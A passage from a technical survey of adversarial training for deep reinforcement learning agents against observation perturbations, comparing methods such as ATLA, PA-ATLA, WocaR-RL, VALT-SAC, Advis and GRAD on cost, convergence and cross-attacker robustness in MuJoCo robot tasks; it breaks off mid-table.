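ATLA took about twice as long to train as plain PPO, and PA-ATLA took nearly four times as long. The two alternating methods spent the same time on optimisation, so the director's smaller output saved no measurable time. The difference between them comes entirely from data collection. An SA-RL attacker produces a false observation with one pass through its own network. PA-AD's actor must also run the agent's network and calculate a gradient through it at every step, whether the agent or the director is learning. Small networks run so quickly that this extra work takes up most of the time per step.

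It is less clear why the actor's gradient did not also slow PA-AD down in 2022. The two studies used different code, and Andam and colleagues ran theirs on CPUs instead of GPUs.

The table also confirms that the attacker doubles the number of steps. ATLA's figure for collecting data is 0.77, twice the 0.38 for the smoothness penalty and WocaR-RL, which run only the agent. Yet ATLA's total is only 16% above the smoothness penalty's and about the same as WocaR-RL's. When simulation takes this little computation, a method that avoids the attacker can use up most of what it saves on its own calculations.

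### Cutting the training in half

A stronger attacker might still make up for the extra training it requires if the agent then needs fewer steps. Sun and colleagues tested this by training ATLA and PA-ATLA agents for 2 million steps instead of 5 million on the smaller robots, and for 5 million instead of 10 million on Ant. The table compares each agent's lowest average reward under the reported attacks. The ATLA agents trained for the full number of steps are the 2021 versions with memory and the smoothness penalty.

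| Robot | ATLA, full | ATLA, reduced | PA-ATLA, full | PA-ATLA, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,232 | 477 | 1,529 | 1,024 |
| Walker2d | 1,224 | 516 | 2,248 | 1,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,576 | 856 | 3,840 | 1,670 |
| Ant | 220 | −18 | 2,986 | 2,403 |

With reduced training, PA-ATLA scores higher than ATLA on every robot. On Ant, it keeps 80% of its full-length score and far exceeds ATLA's score with twice the steps. But on the other three robots, PA-ATLA agents with reduced training score below full-length ATLA agents, and on Walker2d and HalfCheetah they lose more than half of their full-length scores. A better attacker therefore makes up for shorter training only on Ant, where SA-RL has the most trouble learning.

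Some of the loss is in basic skill. On Hopper, the reduced ATLA agent earns a natural reward of 1,763, compared with 3,167 for plain PPO, which also trained for 2 million steps.

### Estimating the worst case

The smoothness penalty needs no attacker, but it does not account for how much harm a wrong action would do. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* illustrates the problem with two bridges across a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. An agent should take the short bridge in clear weather and the wide one in fog. To learn this, the agent needs an estimate of how much reward each route would bring if its observations were unreliable. ATLA measures this reward by running an attacker, while three later methods estimate it from the agent's ordinary experience.

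### WocaR-RL: a critic for the worst case

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* starts from the fact that a false observation matters only through the action it causes. Suppose the trained agent acts deterministically, so that $\pi(\hat s)$ is its action on seeing $\hat s$. The actions that an attacker can cause in state $s$ are then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(\hat s) : \hat s \in B(s)\}.$$

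WocaR-RL trains an extra critic, $\underline{Q}$, to satisfy

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the return after action $a$ if the worst possible attacker controls the observations from the next step onwards. Like the equation for $\tilde V$, this equation has a single solution, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. Unlike RS, this critic accounts for future attacks, so it can detect a situation that is safe now but easy to exploit later.

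The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ is hard to compute exactly, so WocaR-RL uses convex relaxation to find a lower and an upper limit for each number in the action. The resulting box contains every action the attacker can cause, and usually some that it can't. Suppose a robot's two torques are $x$ and $-x$, where $x$ is a sensor reading of 0.5, and the attack budget is 0.1. The first torque can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from −0.6 to −0.4, so the box includes the pair (0.4, −0.6), although no single reading produces it. The extra actions can lower the minimum but not raise it, so the exact solution with the box is a lower bound on the agent's worst-case value.

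For each stored step, the program runs 50 iterations of gradient descent within the box to find the most damaging next action, and trains the critic towards $r + \gamma\,\underline{Q}(s',a')$. The stored step stays valid when the policy changes, because the policy affects this target only through the box, which the program recalculates. WocaR-RL can therefore reuse old data and needs no additional environment steps.

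The agent then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values. In the PPO version, the advantage $A_t$ becomes $A_t + \kappa_1 \underline{Q}(s_t,a_t)$, where $\kappa_1$ sets how much the worst case counts. WocaR-RL also includes a smoothness penalty, weighted by

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a).$$

The weight is large in states where a single bad action would do serious harm. An agent with limited capacity can then focus on acting steadily in those states and be less careful elsewhere.

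The lower bound holds for the exact solution but may not hold for the trained critic. Gradient descent may miss the worst action, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The critic also learns from episodes without attacks, so its estimates may be unreliable in the states an attacker would drive the agent into.

The original code departs further from the theory. Andam and colleagues report that it calculated the box for a budget of 0.01 in every environment, while the HalfCheetah tests used 0.15. With a box that small, the estimate is not a lower bound for the attacks in the tests. They also found that the code left out the state weights $w(s)$.

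On Walker2d, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports that its method, WocaR-RL, earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the worst attack, with about half the samples and half the running time. The 2026 table shows a similar time saving, with WocaR-RL taking 54% as long as PA-ATLA. The robustness result has less support, because WocaR-RL scored lowest of the six defences on all three robots when Andam and colleagues tested them against a larger set of attackers.

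In Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent hops on one leg, while the WocaR-RL agent lowers its body. The paper suggests the hopping may be a sign that the PA-ATLA agent overfit to its training attacker.

### VALT-SAC: one critic for both sides

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* presents virtual alternative training (VALT), which computes the attacker from the agent's own critic instead of training one by reinforcement learning. VALT-SAC combines VALT with SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

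The method first softens the limit on the attacker. Let $p(\hat s|s)$ be uniform random noise within the budget. The attacker chooses $\nu$ to minimise

$$J(\pi\circ\nu) + \alpha\,D_f(\nu\,\|\,p),$$

where $D_f$ measures how far the attacker's distribution is from the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the price of moving away from it. SAC's usual bonus for varied actions adds another term, which the argument does not depend on. With a very high price, the attacker is little more than random noise. As the price approaches zero, it approaches the worst attacker within the budget.

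The central result concerns a fixed agent. The attacker's reward is minus the agent's, and the price it pays enters the two sides' values with opposite signs. Multiplying the attacker's value equation by −1 turns its maximum into a minimum and produces the agent's equation. Hence

$$V_{\text{attacker}}(s) = -V_{\text{agent}}(s), \qquad Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\hat s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q_{\text{agent}}(s,a)\big],$$

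where the agent's values are those under the softened worst attacker. The second equation extends the identity that Russo and Proutiere found for deterministic agents. A critic for the agent therefore contains everything needed to judge a false observation, and a second critic would only learn the same numbers with the sign reversed.

To train its critic, VALT uses the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu,\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}\big[Q(s',a')\big] + \alpha\,D_f(\nu\|p)\Big\}.$$

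The minimum is a one-step problem and needs no trial and error in the environment. If $D_f$ is the KL divergence, for example, a standard calculation gives the answer directly:

$$\nu(\hat s|s) \;\propto\; p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

Suppose only two observations are permitted, and the agent can expect a return of 10 after the first and 8 after the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the attacker sends the second, more damaging one 88% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, it does so 55% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

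As in WocaR-RL, the current policy and attacker affect only the target for the next state, so steps from the buffer remain usable. By the paper's calculation, ATLA and PA-ATLA take twice as many training steps as this framework, which adds none, and they can't reuse old data in the same way. VALT still has to solve the one-step problem for every batch, so it reduces environment steps more than computation.

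VALT depends on an accurate critic. Its critic accounts for later attacks, unlike those behind the early gradient-based attacks, but errors in $Q$ can still lead the attacker to choose the wrong observations. An SA-RL attacker tries its deceptions in the environment, which limits such errors. The softened attacker is also weaker than the worst-case one unless $\alpha$ is very small. The symmetry holds for a fixed agent, so it does not prove that training converges when the agent and attacker change together.

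### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses neither an attacker nor an extra critic. It estimates how likely each ordinary episode would have been if the agent had been under attack, and weights the episode accordingly.

Suppose the agent collected $N$ episodes with policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and let $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ describe how the agent would act under attack. For each step, the program divides the probability that $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives to the agent's action by the probability that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave to it. The weight $\rho$ of an episode is the product of these ratios over all its steps. The estimated return under attack is then

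$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. The probability of an episode also depends on the environment's transitions, but the attack does not alter these, so they cancel in the ratio. Episodes full of actions that an attacker would encourage count for more, and episodes full of actions it would prevent count for less.

The formula for $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ comes from RADIAL, a 2021 defence by Oikarinen and colleagues. Convex relaxation gives the range within which an attacker can move the centre of the agent's bell curve. If an action had a positive advantage, the formula makes it less probable by moving the centre as far from it as the range allows. Otherwise, the formula makes the action more probable by moving the centre as close to it as possible.

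For example, suppose the centre is 0.5 and can range from 0.3 to 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the agent took the action 0.6. If the action was good, the formula moves the centre to 0.3 and the ratio is 0.37. If it was bad, the formula moves the centre to 0.6 and the ratio is 1.13.

These ratios multiply, which is the method's main difficulty. Ten good actions like the one above would reduce an episode's weight to about 0.00005, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. The estimate may then depend on a handful of episodes. Andam and colleagues raise the budget gradually during training, so that $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ starts close to the agent's actual policy. They also calculate the weights over short windows of an episode, and they weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

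$$\hat J = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_{t,i}\,r_{t,i}}{\sum_i \rho_{t,i}}.$$

Dividing by the total weight introduces some bias but makes the estimate much steadier. In the reported tests, estimators that used this division generally produced more robust agents than one that didn't.

The program adds a penalty based on $\hat J$ to PPO's usual loss. One version maximises the estimated return under attack. Two others reduce the gap between that estimate and the ordinary return, one by penalising the squared gap and the other by penalising the gap only when the attack lowers the return. No version was best on every robot, so the choice is another setting to tune.

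Advis relies on strong assumptions about the attacker. Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, but that applies to the return of $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which is an approximation. The advantage used to choose which actions to discourage is calculated as if no later attacks occur, so $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ picks its targets much as RS does and does not plan a sequence of deceptions. The ratios account for damage accumulating over several steps, but an attacker that plans could do more. However, the range of centres is the same kind of box that WocaR-RL uses, and it may include shifts that no single observation could cause. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low. $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is also not a true probability distribution, because its centre depends on the action whose probability is being calculated.

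Advis appears faster than plain PPO in the timing table because it ran five copies of the environment at once and used larger batches. The version with smaller batches, which is a fairer comparison, took 42% longer than plain PPO and 34% less time than ATLA, and it needed half as many environment steps as ATLA. Andam and colleagues also report a higher reward under the worst attack for Advis than for ATLA or PA-ATLA on all three robots.

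These savings apply to agents without memory. Advis and WocaR-RL both rely on convex relaxation, which Zhang and colleagues avoided for their LSTM agents because it took too much computation. Replacing the attacker in recurrent ATLA would probably take longer than the 2026 timings suggest.

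## Does the alternation converge?

Alternating training can fail to converge to the best policy, either because none exists or because the updates don't lead to it. Rewards can also level off during training while the policy is still far from the best one.

### Is there a best policy?

In an ordinary finite MDP, some policy is optimal from every state. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an attacker controls the observations. Their counterexample has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on earns 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and every other choice earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The attacker can report any state in place of the true one.

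| Policy | Return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

These are returns under the worst attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations. Without an attacker, the policy in the top row would earn 100 from any state, but the attacker's false observations make it choose the wrong action every time. The other four policies ignore their observations, so the attacker can't affect them.

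To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay on every report, so it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing from there, where random choice earns 50. No policy is therefore best from all three states. The theorem covers memoryless policies that do not change over time, including random ones. The example also shows that an agent may need to randomise, since every deterministic policy does worse than random choice from at least one state.

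ATLA's goal is less demanding because it maximises the average return over starting states. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that a policy maximising this average exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. The proof is for multi-agent games, which include the single-agent case.

In the ring, the best policy depends on where the agent starts. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, always staying is best, with an average return of 66.7. If the agent always starts in state 1, always staying is the worst choice, and staying about 90% of the time is close to the best.

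Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, avoid the difficulty by allowing the attacker to send only reports that leave the optimal action unchanged. The policy that is best without an attacker is then also the most robust from every state. They consider this restriction realistic for most practical tasks, but it rules out both the ring and the gridworld, where neighbouring cells require different moves. It also seems a strong assumption for robots, because if the best torques vary smoothly with the joint angles, almost any false reading changes the best action a little.

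### Does it matter who commits first?

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* states the goal of robust training as a pair of policies that satisfies

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi\circ\nu) \;=\; \min_\nu \max_\pi J(\pi\circ\nu),$$

and describes ATLA as a way to approximate that pair. On the left, the agent commits to a policy and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker commits first. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side can't exceed the right. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, is possible only if the two sides are equal. If they differ, every pair of policies leaves one side with a reason to change, and alternation has nowhere to stop.

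The paper assumes the equality without proving it. In a one-step problem it holds by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the expected reward is linear in each side's probabilities. Over many steps, a memoryless agent reuses the same probabilities, so its return is no longer linear in them and the theorem does not apply. The equality still holds in finite problems of fixed length if both sides can remember everything they have seen and done.

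It also holds if there is one report that the attacker may send from every state, as in the ring. If the attacker always sends that report, the agent gets no information and can do no better than the best policy that ignores observations. The agent can guarantee itself that same return by using that policy, since the attacker then has no influence. This argument doesn't apply to the MuJoCo robots, whose attackers can only shift each reading slightly.

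The equality is hard to prove even for simpler attacks. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker that alters the agent's rewards but not its observations. According to the paper, nobody had shown that an equilibrium exists for this problem, even for policies stored as tables. The paper proves that one exists for both tables and neural networks. Its proof relies on the return being convex in the attacker's choices, which is true for rewards because the return is a weighted sum of them. A false observation changes which states the agent visits, so the proof doesn't carry over to observation attacks.

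A defender does not strictly need the equality. An attacker can study a finished agent before attacking it, so only the left side matters for safety. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the agent) commits to a policy and a follower (the attacker) observes it and responds. A best policy for the leader can exist even if the two sides differ. The equality matters for ATLA because its training loop makes neither player the leader.

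### A game in which best responses cycle

Alternation can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. In a made-up one-step game, the true state is L or R with equal chance. The attacker may report either one, and the agent earns 1 for naming the true state and 0 otherwise. The attacker starts by reporting the true state, and then the two sides take turns learning their exact best response to each other.

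| Attacker the agent trains against | Agent's best response | Score against this attacker | Score against the next attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports truly | Trust the report | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps the reports | Invert the report | 1 | 0 |
| Reports truly | Trust the report | 1 | 0 |

The cycle then repeats forever. Each side has only one best response at every turn, so ties can't break the cycle. Every new agent scores perfectly against the attacker it trained on and fails completely against the next one. Guessing at random would guarantee an expected score of 1/2 against any attacker, but training never reaches this policy.

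The average of the agent's policies in the cycle does as well as random guessing. This average tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to trust the report or invert it. Exactly one of these choices is right, whatever the attacker reports, so the expected score is 1/2. Averaging the two attackers gives reports that are true half the time. These reports contain no information, so no agent can score above 1/2 against them. The two averages therefore form an equilibrium, although none of the individual policies in the cycle is part of one.

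### Small steps and entropy bonuses

ATLA takes small steps instead of computing exact best responses. To see what such steps do in the same game, let the agent trust the report with probability $1/2 + x$ and let the attacker report truly with probability $1/2 + y$. The expected score is

$$\big(\tfrac12+x\big)\big(\tfrac12+y\big)+\big(\tfrac12-x\big)\big(\tfrac12-y\big) = \tfrac12 + 2xy.$$

The agent's gradient is $2y$, and the attacker's is $-2x$. If the two sides take small steps in turn, the point $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$ and stays at roughly the same distance from it. Its average position matches the equilibrium, but training may stop anywhere on the circle.

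An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, turns the circle into an inward spiral. With weight $\tau$, it adds about $-4\tau x$ to the agent's gradient, which pulls $x$ back towards zero. At $\tau = 0.01$, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 6% per circuit. Zhang and colleagues added such a bonus to ATLA to encourage exploration, so any stabilising effect was probably a side benefit. The 6% figure does not apply to robots, whose rewards have a different scale. The bonus also suits this game because the solution is completely random. On other tasks, a large bonus would make the agent too random.

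Training the attacker more thoroughly also helps. If the attacker learns its best response after every small step by the agent, the agent's score is $1/2 - |x|$. Each gradient step by the agent raises this score until $x$ is within about one step of zero. This suggests giving the attacker several updates for each of the agent's. Zhang and colleagues kept the ratio at one to one, so their results don't show whether more attacker training would have helped their robots.

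### What the saved agents show

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that training reliably converged in all their environments. They also saved the recurrent agents trained with the smoothness penalty at five points during training and attacked each saved version with RS. The table gives the average reward under this attack.

| Robot | 20% of training | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
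| Hopper | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 216 | 1,903 | 3,040 | 3,040 | 4,136 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,986 | 3,986 | 4,911 | 4,571 | 4,806 |

The Hopper agent has not settled. It loses 937 points in the last fifth of training, with a standard error of about 125 on that difference. Its natural reward also falls from 3,440 to 1,161 between the first two saved versions, then recovers to 3,013 by the third. On Walker2d, natural reward drops from 3,506 to 2,203 between 40% and 60% of training, while the reward under RS falls by more than half. Ant and HalfCheetah look steadier, but each has two neighbouring entries with identical averages and standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

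Still, these agents did more than cycle. RS fits a new value function to each agent it attacks, and on all four robots the final agent scores higher under RS than the first saved version. On Hopper, the score triples. In the L/R game, by contrast, a newly trained attacker reduces every agent in the cycle to zero, so the scores under attack would never improve.

The swings in natural reward could be a sign of partial cycling. An agent in the L/R game that switches between trusting and inverting the report would alternate between scores of 1 and 0 when nobody attacks it. But PPO can also produce swings like these without an attacker, and Zhang and colleagues give no saved versions of plain PPO for comparison. The 2021 study doesn't include a more direct test, which would run each saved agent against attackers from earlier rounds. An agent that had cycled would do badly against some of them.

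The last version of an agent may not be the most robust. Under RS, the Hopper agent at 80% of training scores far higher than the final one. Zhang and colleagues report only RS results for the earlier versions, so the ranking might be different under SA-RL.

### Raising the budget gradually

The 2021 agents faced the attacker's full budget from the start, whereas Andam and colleagues considered it important for convergence to increase the budget gradually. Their schedule used the full budget only for the last 500,000 training steps. They give no results without the schedule, so the size of its effect is unknown.

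The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The 2021 agents trained for longer, with different learning rates and an older version of the simulator. A schedule may matter more in a short run, where an agent that falls over constantly at the start has less time to recover.

The L/R game suggests another reason why a small budget helps. Suppose the attacker can interfere in only a fraction $\beta$ of episodes and the agent gets a true report in the rest. If $\beta$ is below 1/2, reports are right more often than wrong, so the agent's best response is always to trust them, and the attacker's is to swap the report whenever it can. Training then settles at a score of $1-\beta$. The cycle returns only when $\beta$ exceeds 1/2.

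This may also be why ATLA makes progress on robots at all. The agent can still infer a lot about its true state from a reading that is off by at most 15% of its usual spread. The game with unlimited false reports is much harsher. However, a schedule only postpones any instability at the full budget, because the agent eventually has to train at that budget.

The schedule also starts the agent against a reduced version of an attack learned at the full budget. Shrinking the most damaging large attack may not produce the most damaging small one, so the agent probably faces a weaker attack early on than the reduced budget would allow.

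### How the strongest attacker can trap the agent

Li and colleagues analysed what happens when an agent follows the gradient of its return under the strongest attacker, which they call adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO). Let $\tilde J(\theta)$ be this return for an agent with weights $\theta$. They prove that after $K$ updates,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \tilde J(\theta_k)\big\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + \frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

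The left side is the average squared size of the gradient, which is zero when no small change to the policy would help to first order. On the right, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is how far the first policy falls short of the best one, and $L$ and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ limit how abruptly the gradients can change. The first term halves each time the number of updates quadruples. The second depends on the attacker's error $\delta$, and more updates do not reduce it. If the attacker is poorly trained, the agent's progress may level off while it is optimizing the wrong objective.

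The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the agent's return curves around the attacker's best choice. The theorem assumes that $\mu$ is positive, so that a small change in the agent causes only a small change in its worst-case attacker. The L/R game violates this assumption because its score is linear in $y$. The attacker's best response jumps from swapping every report to swapping none as the agent's trust falls past 1/2. The theorem also requires a nearly exact attacker at each step, whereas ATLA's attacker is updated only once per step.

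Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a policy that small changes can't improve, which may be much worse than the best one. Li and colleagues found such policies in a problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of starting policies led to a robust policy with a low return.

They argue that the strongest attacker creates these traps. For example, a robot that has learned to stand still is hard to fool but earns little reward. To learn to run, it must first take clumsy steps. Without an attacker, those steps already earn more than standing still, so the gradient leads towards running. With the strongest attacker, the clumsy robot falls over and earns less than it would by standing still, so the gradient leads back to standing still.

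The same pattern appears in their MuJoCo results, which compare plain PPO with a PPO version of ARPO.

| Robot | Natural, plain PPO | Natural, ARPO | Worst attack, plain PPO | Worst attack, ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

ARPO's agents are more robust on every robot, but they lose between 32% and 72% of their natural reward. On Ant, the agent scores nearly the same with and without an attack because it never moves very fast.

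Li and colleagues' remedy, bilevel ARPO (BARPO), trains the agent against a weaker attacker. Like MAD, this attacker chooses the observation that most changes the agent's distribution over actions, rather than the one that most reduces the return. This change raised natural reward by 75% to 156% compared with ARPO. It also raised reward under the worst attack, by 4% on Hopper, 61% on Ant, 173% on Walker2d and 209% on HalfCheetah. The full version of BARPO adds the ordinary PPO objective, which gives the agent a direct incentive to perform well without an attack.

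The result fits the warning in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a training attack can be too strong as well as too weak. How far this applies to ATLA is uncertain. Memoryless ATLA lost only 14% to 30% of its natural reward in the 2021 study, possibly because its attacker was never close to the strongest. Li and colleagues compared BARPO with three defences that do not train an attacker, but not with ATLA or PA-ATLA.

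Some of the lost reward may also be unavoidable, because an agent may have to act more cautiously to be robust. Under Li and colleagues' restriction on the attacker, however, an agent could in principle be fully robust without losing any reward, so any loss must come from the training process.

### Letting the agent anticipate the attacker

In ATLA, the agent's gradient treats the attacker as fixed, although the attacker will respond to the agent. Leader-follower training includes that response in the gradient. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) does this in ERNIE, which uses a smoothness penalty.

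ERNIE finds the worst change $\delta^K$ by taking $K$ gradient steps. The result depends on the policy's weights $\theta$, so the full gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^K}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta^K}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second measures how a change in the policy would alter the attack.

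In the L/R game, suppose the attacker responds to the agent with one step of size $\eta$, which changes $y$ to $y - 2\eta x$. An agent that accounts for this response has an extra term of $-4\eta x$ in its gradient. This term has the same form as the one from an entropy bonus and also turns the circle into an inward spiral, but unlike the bonus, it doesn't reward randomness for its own sake.

ERNIE introduced the leader-follower form to make training more stable, and reports that it performs better than the ordinary version when the disturbance is light. The method works because its attacker is a short calculation that a program can differentiate. An SA-RL attacker is trained through many batches of trial and error, and differentiating through all of them would take a great deal of computation. A rougher way to give the agent the leader's role in ATLA is to train the attacker much faster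 than the agent, so that the attacker has nearly finished responding before the agent's next update.

### Training against a growing set of attackers

Cycling is possible because each agent trains only against the latest attacker and can forget how to handle earlier ones. One remedy is to keep the old attackers. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general method for large games from 2017, keeps a set of policies for each side. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, adapted it to robust training and called the result GRAD. It repeats these steps:

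1. The program runs every saved agent against every saved attacker and records the average rewards in a table.
2. It solves this table as a game, which gives a probability for each saved agent and each saved attacker. These two mixtures are an equilibrium among the saved policies.
3. It trains a new agent against attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture and adds it to the set.
4. It trains a new attacker against agents drawn from the agents' mixture and adds that too.

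The process stops when neither the new agent nor the new attacker does better against the opposing mixture than its own side's equilibrium mixture does. The final defence is a mixture of agents, with one drawn for each episode.

In the L/R game, PSRO stops after two additions. It starts with an agent that trusts the report and an attacker that reports truthfully. The best new attacker swaps the reports, and the best new agent inverts them. The table now has scores of 1 in two opposite corners and 0 in the other two, so the equilibrium gives each policy a probability of 1/2. No new policy can do better against this equilibrium, and the mixture of agents guarantees a score of 1/2.

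Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and there is a fixed number of discrete actions. Suppose each new policy comes within $e/4$ of the true best response, and the process stops when the total gain from the two new policies is below $e/2$. Even with perfect best responses, the two sides could then gain at most $e/2 + e/4 + e/4 = e$ between them. Until then, every round must add a deterministic policy not already in the sets. The process must end because there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

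The alternation may take a very long time to end, because in the worst case it has to add every policy. An agent with ten possible observations and four actions has $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic memoryless policies. The proof also doesn't cover the MuJoCo robots, which have continuous actions and observations, and PPO can't guarantee a policy within $e/4$ of the best response. The theorem explains why the method should avoid cycles, but it doesn't show that GRAD converged in the experiments.

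Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on the four usual robots and on Humanoid, a more complex two-legged robot. They used recurrent agents and PA-AD attackers, and raised the budget from zero over the first half of training. From one step to the next, the training attackers could change the error in their false readings by only about a fifth of the budget.

For the main test, Liang and colleagues trained new PA-AD attackers against each finished agent, both with this extra limit and without it. They report that GRAD was more robust than earlier defences, including PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL, in both cases. The ordinary attacks, without the limit, are the more informative test because GRAD had not trained on them. The paper shows these results in a chart without exact scores.

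The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from keeping old attackers. One baseline, a PA-ATLA agent trained with the same gradually changing attacks, should separate the effect of the saved policies from that of the attacker. But GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million. Zhang and colleagues' saved agents became much more robust later in training, so the extra steps alone could account for some of GRAD's lead. The longer training is also a practical obstacle, since GRAD took about 20 hours on one graphics card for each of the smaller robots and about 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

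## Does robustness against the training attacker carry over to other attackers?

In alternating training, an agent trains only against the attacks its opponent learns. ATLA's agents train against SA-RL, which sets the false observation directly, while PA-ATLA's agents train against PA-AD, which picks a direction in which to push the agent's action. Testing both kinds of agent against both attackers shows how far their robustness depends on the attacker they trained against.

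### The 2022 cross-test

Sun and colleagues ran this test on the four robots, using the 2021 ATLA agents with memory and the smoothness penalty. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. It includes SA-PPO for comparison, since those agents trained with the penalty but against neither attacker.

| Robot | Attack | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-RL | 1,076 | 1,772 | 1,529 |
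| Hopper | PA-AD | 856 | 1,232 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-RL | 2,908 | 3,663 | 3,450 |
| Walker2d | PA-AD | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-RL | 3,028 | 5,058 | 4,872 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-RL | 2,511 | 3,765 | 3,694 |
| Ant | PA-AD | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

On every robot, ATLA scores higher than PA-ATLA under SA-RL but lower under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because an agent adapts to the type of attacker it meets in training. ATLA leads by only 71 to 243 points under SA-RL, about two standard errors on each robot, whereas PA-ATLA leads by 1,024 to 2,766 points under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues therefore consider PA-ATLA more robust in general.

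The imbalance may arise because the agent meets different mistakes in training depending on the attacker. PA-AD shifts the agent's action as far as it can in every direction it tries, so a PA-ATLA agent has probably met most of the mistakes that SA-RL could cause. SA-RL often fails to find the perturbations that change the action most, especially on Ant, so an ATLA agent gets little practice at recovering from them.

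ATLA's lead over PA-ATLA under SA-RL may also be larger than the table shows. ATLA's scores match those in the 2021 study, in which Zhang and colleagues kept the most damaging of 100 to 200 attackers. Sun and colleagues say they used settings tuned for plain PPO in their SA-RL tests. If they searched less thoroughly for damaging attackers, PA-ATLA's scores in the table are too high.

### Specialised agents or a stronger attack?

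PA-AD might lower ATLA's scores simply because it is the stronger attack, whatever the agent trained against. To separate the two explanations, let $J_{SP}$ be the reward of the agent that trained against SA-RL and now faces PA-AD, and define $J_{SS}$, $J_{PS}$ and $J_{PP}$ in the same way. Then

$$g = \tfrac12\big[(J_{SS}-J_{SP}) + (J_{PS}-J_{PP})\big]$$

is the average extra damage that PA-AD does to the two agents, and

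$$h = \tfrac12\big[(J_{SS}-J_{SP}) + (J_{PP}-J_{PS})\big]$$

is the average benefit of facing a familiar attacker. If PA-AD were stronger by the same amount against both agents, $h$ would be zero.

| Robot | Extra damage from PA-AD, $g$ | Benefit of a familiar attacker, $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −226 | 766 |
| Walker2d | 1,821 | 619 |
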